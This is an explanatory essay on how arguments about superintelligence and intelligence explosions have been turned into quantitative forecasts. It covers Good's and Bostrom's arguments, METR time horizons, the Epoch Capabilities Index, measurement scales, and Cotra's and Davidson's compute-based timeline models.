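# Turning arguments about superintelligence into quantitative forecasts

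## The intelligence explosion argument and what a model of it must supply

Superintelligence is intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. The best-known argument that it could arrive quickly starts from the fact that AI research is intellectual work. Once AI systems can do that work well, they can build better AI systems, which do the work better still. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If recursive self-improvement speeds up progress enough, the result is an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

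For decades people made this argument mostly in words. From the 1980s on, a few computer scientists wrote equations for it (Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*), and in the past ten years economists and AI researchers have built many more models. Many of the points on which those models differ are already in the original argument, which is less than a page long.

### Good's argument

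Irving John Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, spent most of his pages on a theory of how the brain stores meaning. The passage people remember comes near the start, and it has four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
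2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Whether it would be docile is a separate question from how fast it would improve.

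The third step follows from the first two almost by definition, but the fourth does not follow from the third. As Ord points out, it depends on an iteration that Good left implicit: the first machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and so on. Good did not say how much better each machine is than its designer. If each is 10 per cent better, the latest machine after fifty generations is 117 times as capable as the first. If the improvement instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, every machine still designs a better one, as the third step requires, but capability levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. The third step also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Fifty generations take half a century at one a year, but only about a year at one a week.

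The phrase "far surpass" also leaves a quantity unspecified, since it names a position on a scale without giving the scale. Good came closest to a number when answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when people could make human brains in the usual way. Good thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human attainments could get ultraintelligence at double the cost. He offered no evidence for this strong claim, which implies that the human level and the level far beyond it are close together in the effort they require.

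Good's biggest unstated assumption is in the word "unquestionably". The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the kind of premise it needs, which he called the proportionality thesis. It says that among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. That may be false. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) respond to Good's sentence that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if a shortage of some other input slows the self-improvement loop.

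### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a step towards numbers in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes out Bostrom's formula as

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is its rate of increase. O is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom gave no units for I, O or R, as Benthall complains, so nobody can put measurements into the formula as it stands. It is still useful for working out what different beliefs imply.

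Suppose the system does part of the improving itself, so that O grows in step with I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to the current level of intelligence, and intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall then lets recalcitrance rise in step with intelligence too. The two effects cancel at high levels of intelligence, so the rate of improvement approaches a constant and intelligence grows linearly, without an explosion. If recalcitrance instead falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the rate grows with the square of I, and the solution reaches infinity at a finite date.

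Bostrom's illustrative curve is hyperbolic. According to the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), intelligence on this curve doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks growth assumptions this strong need much better support than they have received, and he gives reasons to expect recalcitrance to rise. In drug development, for example, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

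Bostrom did not offer the curve as a forecast. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, collects his caveats in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to one of his critics. Bostrom says that the equations are "intended for illustration only", and that their assumption about recalcitrance would fail as a system neared the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. But the exercise does show where the disagreement lies, because the same formula produces a straight line or an infinite spike depending only on how R behaves. Neither Bostrom nor Benthall had measured R, and Benthall concedes that his argument is not decisive.

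### Returns on reinvestment, and Hanson's doubts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the same institute, had already proposed studying that behaviour in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The paper asks about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligent a system becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky introduced the question with the example of the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, but said he was not arguing by analogy. A nuclear chain reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, and dies out if k is below 1. The Chicago reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes.

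Yudkowsky sorted opinions about AI by the value of k they imply. A k below 1 implies a "fizzle". On this view, most problems require exponentially more computing for each further step in performance, so a million copies of John von Neumann would accomplish only slightly more than one. A k a little above 1 implies a "combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. A k far above 1 implies an explosion, which is Yudkowsky's own view. His main evidence is that human ancestors did not need exponentially more evolutionary selection to make large gains in ability. He adds that people have never been able to use their discoveries to make their own brains larger or faster, as an AI could.

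Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view, roughly, to the economist Robin Hanson. The two had argued the matter out in late 2008 in a long series of blog posts, which they later collected as a book. They used the word "foom" for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Hanson does expect fast growth in general, and Yudkowsky cites him as predicting that the world economy would come to double every month to every year. But Hanson doubts that a single project, starting with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, could pull away from everybody else, since the rest of the world is also innovating as hard as it can. Anyone writing an equation for the growth of "intelligence" therefore has to specify whether it describes one system, one company or the whole field, because an answer for one does not carry over to the others.

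Yudkowsky proposed to resolve such disputes by formalising them in stages. Someone would first translate each position into growth curves and state which historical facts, on that view, rule out which curves. The positions would then be put into a common format so that readers could compare them piece by piece. The last and most ambitious stage was to build a single model covering a wide range of possible curves, weight the curves by how well they fit history, sample from those that remained, and then alter parts of the model to see how much the answers changed.

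He hoped for only a handful of yes-or-no answers from this, and he thought the arrival date of advanced AI was close to unknowable. His central estimate and his colleague Carl Shulman's were forty-five years apart. Modellers have since adopted much of the method, often to forecast arrival dates, which he thought it could not do.

### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

Bostrom classed takeoffs by duration, with slow ones lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. But it is hard to tell when a takeoff starts and ends. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a criterion that anyone could check with economic statistics. Under this criterion, quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first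 one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, while doubling in one year means 100 per cent. Christiano was in effect asking whether the world would pass through the first rate on its way to the second. He expected that it would, because people would build weaker systems before stronger ones, and the weaker ones would already be transforming the economy.

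"Slow" is a misleading label here because a takeoff that Christiano counts as slow could finish within a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

The criterion can be applied to other time spans, and AI Impacts, a research group, tested it on estimates of world output going back to prehistory. They looked for periods in which output doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled within four times that number. They found two, both before 3000 BC, and the earlier one roughly coincides with the start of farming. A fast takeoff in this sense would be very rare but perhaps not unprecedented, although the records for those millennia are too sparse to be strong evidence.

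In 2021, Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's definition leaves out the outcome he considers most likely. He expects growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, so economists would never record a year of explosive growth. If he is right, world output is the wrong measure because it would show nothing unusual until it was too late. Christiano's definition can be checked, but it assumes that AI would visibly affect the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful, which is part of what the two men disagree about.

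### Terms that the models share

Most current models measure AI development at least partly in terms of computation. Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train an AI system. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when a new method reaches the same level with half the calculations. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Matching its error in predicting text took about 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019, so efficiency doubled roughly every nine months. They add that a fuller accounting would have to include gains in practical abilities and the way some improvements depend on scale.

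Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with ten times the training compute and algorithms ten times as efficient has a hundred times the effective compute. This measure puts hardware and algorithms on one scale, but it treats them as interchangeable.

A doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. In exponential growth it stays constant, but the growth can be slow. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest, which grows exponentially without producing a "wealth explosion". The money takes about seventy years to double.

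In faster-than-exponential growth the doubling times shrink, and how they shrink determines whether the growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. If successive doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, halving each time, infinitely many of them fit into two years, so the growth is singular. If they take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months and so on (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5), the doubling times still shrink, but their total grows without limit, so the growth is not singular. Ord shows that the equations most modellers use leave out this second possibility, so any faster-than-exponential growth in them is singular.

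An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input changes by 1 per cent. If 1 per cent more researchers make progress 0.5 per cent faster, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 40 per cent. Modellers like elasticities because they can multiply them along a chain of causes, such as better algorithms leading to more capable AI, which leads to faster research.

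Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so modellers often run a Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain parameter a range of plausible values, draw one value for each at random, run the model, and repeat this many thousands of times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the answer is, given the uncertainty in the inputs. Forecasters usually report the median, the value with half the results on either side of it. An average would often be meaningless, because runs in which the event never happens have no date to include. However many draws the modeller makes, the simulation explores only the curves that the modeller wrote down.

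### What a model has to supply

To turn Good's paragraph into a forecast, a modeller has to fill five gaps.

1. A capability variable, to stand where "better" and "far surpass" stood. Bostrom himself saw how hard this is. MIRI quotes his remark that if someone established that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, "we would have no idea" what it could actually do. Many recent models use the efficiency of AI systems instead, which is easier to measure, but Ord notes that these describe an explosion of efficiency and leave the explosion of intelligence unmodelled.

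2. A date or threshold for automation. Good's loop begins only when machines can do the design work. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec tied the arrival of human-level AI to a computer matching his estimate of the brain's power, a hundred teraflops (a hundred trillion calculations a second). Yudkowsky points out that such computers existed by 2008, several years early, and that human-level AI did not come with them.

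3. A law of growth, which gives the rate of improvement for every level of capability and also covers what happens when growth runs into limits. A well-known model from 1960 extended the hyperbolic growth of world population and had it reaching infinity by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

4. Parameter values from data. Cunningham and colleagues give an idea of what can replace "unquestionably". They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many AI tests, and calculate that AI progress would accelerate without outside help if each one-point gain raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since the launch of coding agents is 9 per cent, and they think it has been rising.

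5. An output that could prove wrong, such as a date, a doubling time or a test score. Good did supply one. He judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his sense of timing and leaves the argument about growth where it was, because nothing in that argument depended on the date.

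## Choosing a measure of AI capability

Forecasters who want a single number for an AI system's capability usually use either the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research group. Cunningham and colleagues say these are the common choices and that both have flaws. Both measures start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. METR compares AI systems with people, while Epoch compares them with one another.

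### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times the tasks by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, an average which one very slow attempt doesn't raise much. The AI then tries each task six times.

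The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as in the short account in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The curve has a simple form in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (h / t)^b

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b describes how steeply the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are even, or 50 per cent. Suppose b is 1 and the horizon is two hours. The odds are then 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, on half-hour tasks and 1 to 4, or 20 per cent, on eight-hour tasks. So the model has a horizon of two hours at 50 per cent reliability and half an hour at 80 per cent. METR reports horizons at both levels but not at 99 per cent, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

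The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks an AI can complete, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every task at the horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to each task, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, and somebody who already knows the project might need much less.

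The human completion times are the least reliable part of the measurement. When METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Statistical choices also matter more as models come closer to completing the suite's longest tasks. When METR (2026) corrected an error in its curve fitting in March, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent, while those of older models changed less.

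The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor too, so the doubling time stays the same. It would change only if the error grew with task length. This could happen if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

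### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Recent models can finish tasks that take a skilled person several working days, and on coding and optimisation tasks they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites the news site The Information and puts the length of these tasks at about a work week, but this figure is imprecise because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

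Models did worse where the work needed judgement. In one new task, they had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. The best recent models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, were graded "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

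When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark cannot follow AI progress for long, because models soon go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it. The ECI gets around this by combining many benchmarks. The method, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2025, gives every model an ability a, and every benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness s. It then predicts each model's score on each benchmark:

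score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together best reproduce all the known scores. If the steepness s is 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. One more unit of ability raises the score to 73 per cent, a second to 88 and a third to 95. Because each extra unit adds only a few points near the top, an easy benchmark does little to separate strong models, and estimates of their ability depend on harder benchmarks.

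Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together, so it can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model and a mid-level model were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the mid-level model and a new model were both tested on a hard one. The mid-level model's scores link the two benchmarks, which lets Epoch place all three models on one scale.

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the index's zero or the size of its unit. If Epoch added ten to every ability and every difficulty, the formula would predict the same scores, because only the difference between ability and difficulty matters. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving the steepnesses would also leave the predictions unchanged. Somebody therefore has to choose two reference points by convention, as with the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale, and an ECI score means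 little except in comparison with other scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index in November 2026, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

### Rankings and distances

Both measures rank AI systems, but a takeoff forecast also has to compare the sizes of gains to tell whether progress is speeding up. This requires a cardinal scale, on which distances are meaningful, rather than an ordinal scale, which gives only the order. Temperature is cardinal because each additional degree is the same amount of warming. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no cardinal scale. Every available number measures something related to capability, but the relation may be badly distorted, so a small gain on a benchmark could be a very large gain in ability, or the reverse.

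Chess shows how much the choice of scale matters. In the Elo rating system, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, ignoring draws. A chess program might start level with a fixed opponent and gain 50 points every year.

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

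The program's Elo rating rises linearly, its odds of winning grow exponentially, and its chance of winning levels off, although all three columns describe the same games. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a player's strength in an underlying model of odds, and complains about papers that report "only linear" progress in chess when "exponential" would describe it equally well.

The same progress could look exponential when measured by METR's time horizon and linear when measured by the ECI. METR's curve depends on the logarithm of the horizon, which rises linearly if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If ECI points tracked that logarithm closely, they would rise linearly too. Both descriptions would be correct, since Epoch could publish e^a instead of its capability estimate a, rewrite its formula to match, and fit the benchmark scores exactly as well.

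A forecaster can reduce the effect of the choice of scale by predicting an event, such as the date when AI can do a particular job. Switching to another scale that ranks systems in the same order does not change whether the event has happened. But to extrapolate to that date, the forecaster must choose the scale on which the past trend will continue as a straight line, and the data may not be enough to identify it.

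### What survives a change of scale

Ord asks which conclusions about an intelligence explosion hold on any scale. He calls two measures similar if each grows without bound whenever the other does. A quantity and its logarithm are similar. In the earlier example, the doubling time keeps halving, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times and reaches infinity after two years. Each doubling adds the same amount to the logarithm, so the logarithm reaches infinity at the same time. Growth that is singular on one scale is therefore singular on every similar scale.

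Growth that is merely faster than exponential can look slower on a different scale. In the earlier example with doublings of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months and so on, the quantity outgrows every exponential, but its logarithm grows only about exponentially, and the logarithm of that logarithm rises in roughly a straight line. This is awkward for forecasters because the only conclusion that survives such changes of scale is about growth to infinity, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects that literally to happen. People mostly want to know how quickly AI will improve over the next few years, and the answer depends on the scale.

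Some measures are not similar at all, because one can go to infinity while the other stops at a finite value. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, the average time a machine runs before something goes wrong. It goes to infinity as reliability reaches 100 per cent, and a machine that never fails at a certain kind of job is not a paradox. He thinks the time horizon behaves in much the same way, and METR's curve supports this. For any fixed task length t, the odds of success grow without limit as the time horizon h does, so the success rate approaches 100 per cent. An infinite time horizon would mean that the system completes every task of the kinds METR tests, however long.

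A system with an infinite time horizon on METR's tests would be remarkable, but not infinitely intelligent. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience, which METR doesn't test. Another system might solve far harder problems of the same kind with much less computing. Ord compares this with the history of black holes. The equations Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916 went to infinity at a black hole's outer boundary, and physicists needed decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates and not from anything physical there. A spike in a capability chart could likewise come from the choice of measure. Ord also doubts that a longer time horizon would by itself do much to shorten each round of the feedback loop, since the time horizon measures the length of the tasks a system can complete, not how fast it works.

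### Why most models track efficiency

Many modellers avoid these problems by using algorithmic efficiency instead of intelligence in their equations. Efficiency has a natural unit, because halving the training compute needed to reach a given capability means the same thing whether the system is weak or strong. The modeller still needs a test of whether two systems are equally capable, but the test doesn't have to measure how much better one is than the other.

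Efficiency also converts easily into research effort. Once AI can do a researcher's job, doubling the efficiency of running it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Ord says such a model describes something that might better be called a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and the fastest route presumably combines the two.

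The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently, which makes it a form of capability per unit of input. Most takeoff models instead measure efficiency by the compute needed to reach a given score on a given test, and that compute can fall a great deal without the system getting any better at learning new skills.

The drawback of the substitution is that we can't infer from a forecast of efficiency what the systems will be able to do. For example, we can't use the equation to determine whether a million copies of a competent researcher would match one mind far better than any researcher. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make present systems good at everything. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. If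 good answers to a task can't be automatically distinguished from bad ones, the system has no reliable reward to learn from, and its performance might level off.

### Narrow and broad capability

Capability may therefore rise in some areas and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues' model separates narrow capability, meaning skill at the tasks that improve AI, from broad capability, meaning skill at the wider range of work that people pay for. The feedback loop needs only narrow capability, so AI could get better at finding more efficient algorithms, and AI research could accelerate, with little effect on most of the economy. They also consider a worse case for the loop itself, in which AI excels at certain kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of improvement that AI research needs, and the remaining kinds limit progress.

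AI capability is uneven across tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models interpret images poorly. The same note puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. It also mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on a set of freelance programming jobs. Price should be a decent guide to the hours a job takes, so even within software, a task's length doesn't always predict how difficult it is for an AI.

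Changes in the pace of progress also vary by area. Epoch AI checked four measures for signs that AI progress had sped up. The three that showed an acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies have deliberately trained their models and a computer can check the answers. The fourth, from a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no similar speed-up, but Epoch had only about a year of earlier data and could easily have missed one.

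The ECI averages over much of this unevenness, so models with similar scores can perform quite differently on a particular kind of work. Hong gave six recent models tasks from Epoch's own work and had people grade the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two have similar ECI scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

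### What checkable tasks leave out

A modeller might extend the time-horizon trend to estimate when AI could take over AI research. The trend comes mostly from tasks that a computer can score. Research also involves deciding which questions are worth asking and whether a surprising result is real, and nobody has a quick automatic test for either. The estimated date therefore applies only to the checkable part of research, and the modeller has to guess how much later the rest will be automated.

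The error probably makes forecasts too optimistic about speed, because the tasks that are easiest to score are also the easiest to train on. METR found that AI performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The writer Ramez Naam estimates a much larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He used data from inside two AI companies to estimate the length of the real assignments their models can finish with 80 per cent reliability. Faisal reports that the estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Horizons based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

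Those ratios are rough, because Naam calculated the benchmark horizons from ECI scores rather than from direct tests of the same models. Some real assignments may also be impossible to complete, an objection he addresses in an addendum. If a tenth of them were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 89 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Still, only a very large correction would close a gap of more than thirtyfold.

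One argument for relying on checkable tasks anyway is that much of AI research is itself checkable. A new training method either reaches a given level of performance with less compute or it doesn't. If improvements of that kind are enough to keep the feedback loop going, a measure of narrow skill may be the right one for estimating how fast AI research will go, though a poor guide to everything else. But testing a method can require a large and expensive experiment, and somebody has to choose which experiments to run. Skill at that choice, often called research taste, is what the time horizon measures least well. The best evidence about judgement in METR's update is a move from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year, and two grades without numbers are not enough to fit a curve.

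## Forecasts based on computing power

The oldest way to tie forecasts of advanced AI to data is to estimate how much computing power a human-level mind needs, then project when that much will become affordable. This method doesn't require measuring intelligence. Moravec used it in 1988 to predict human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky describes several later attempts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In 2001, for example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated that a thousand-dollar computer would match the brain in 2023.

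Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing needed to run a mind. Developers of modern AI systems first have to train them, which takes far more computing than running them. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated the computing needed for training instead.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The question has two parts: how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could pay for it.

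For the first part, Cotra treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations, went into "training" it. She counted this in six ways, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI summarises them in a guide to her report.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
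| Short horizon | Training a brain-like network, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training a brain-like network, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Training a brain-like network, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
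| Evolution | The activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The evolution anchor is ten trillion times the lifetime anchor, which is itself about 100,000 times the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020.

Cotra calculated the evolution anchor by assuming that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. For the lifetime anchor, she raised the raw figure tenfold because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because the raw figure implied that some AI projects had already had a good chance of success.

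Cotra gave most of the weight to the three horizon anchors. For these, she multiplied the computation a brain-like network would do in each second of experience by the number of seconds of experience it would need. Larger networks need more examples to learn from, and each example lasts as long as it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped, a duration Cotra called the effective horizon length. (METR's time horizon instead measures the tasks a finished system can do.) A network learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a research programme might get it only after months. Cotra considered effective horizon lengths from one second to a billion seconds, or 32 years, and named the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty.

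The second part of the question depends on three trends. Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two or three years. Together, these trends increase effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithms, about 2.5-fold a year, or tenfold every 2.5 years. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations. The medium-horizon anchor is 11.5 factors of ten above that, so closing the gap at this rate would take about 29 years, until 2049.

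Cotra's full calculation assumes a rapid rise in spending before 2025 and later ceilings on all three trends, but it gives a similar date. The median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She put the chance of transformative AI at about 8 per cent before 2030 and 78 per cent before 2100. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, mainly because she thought AI able to automate most AI research would be enough to transform the world soon afterwards, and should take less computation to build than AI that can do all of science.

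### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky thought that Cotra had carefully estimated the wrong quantity. He pointed out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use electricity too differently for that comparison to be useful. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know so little about how the brain computes.

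In his account, the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need given that knowledge. The first is easy to graph. The second is much harder to graph, and we know almost nothing about the third. Biology supplies one data point, which is the amount of computing power evolution needed, using methods quite unlike an engineer's.

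Cotra's model includes better algorithms, but Yudkowsky objected that it treats them as reducing the computation a fixed method needs, when researchers would in fact switch to a different method. If the computation required for a task halves every two or three years, he argued, then someone using only the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, which beat professional Go players a decade later, with 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo used. Yudkowsky thought it absurd that such a modest amount of extra hardware could have made up for the methods of 2006, when researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with several layers.

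This is a good argument against using a single exchange rate between hardware and knowledge over long periods. Yudkowsky also concluded that, because knowledge accumulates, an estimate based on today's most efficient known method will usually be too high. He gave the example of someone who calculated in about 2006 that re-running evolution would take some 10^43 operations, and concluded that AI was a long way off. Researchers later built ever larger networks by gradient descent, an older method that adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce errors and needs far less computation than an evolutionary search.

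He also noted that forecasters tend to place human-level AI thirty years ahead, as Cotra's 2020 report did. Cotra had tried to show, however, that her method would also have pointed to about 2050 if used in earlier years.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, defended the report. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he says most of the critique targets assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how developers will build transformative AI. Cotra had chosen to study one brute-force route, training a single enormous model, because it seemed feasible and would give a rough latest date. She also said her model probably underestimated the chance of transformative AI by the later dates, because researchers would have found other routes by then. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific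 criticisms he had heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive.

Yudkowsky didn't accept it as a limit either. Ignorance can raise the amount of computing power required as well as lower it, and Cotra's own estimates were many orders of magnitude above what Moravec had thought sufficient. Karnofsky's defence works best against people who think advanced AI must be a century away, because they need a reason to believe that even a wasteful method would fail for that long. It is a much weaker argument for 2050 as the most likely date.

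### Davidson's model of gradual automation

Cotra's three trends depend only on the date. Yudkowsky questioned a similar assumption in about 2004, when Kurzweil was projecting that computing power would grow steadily for decades after human-level AI arrived. Yudkowsky asked him whether AI researchers who think thousands of times faster than people wouldn't break the trend. Kurzweil replied that their faster research was what would keep it going.

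*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) made the trends depend on AI. Tom Davidson, who worked at the same foundation as Cotra, kept her estimates of the training required. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms would find automation profitable and could adapt to it within a year, and that there would be enough computing power to replace everybody doing the work. AI at the 20 per cent threshold could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Davidson admits that this threshold is fairly arbitrary. At 5 per cent, a single success such as driverless cars could be enough to reach it, and at 50 per cent AI might already have transformed the economy.

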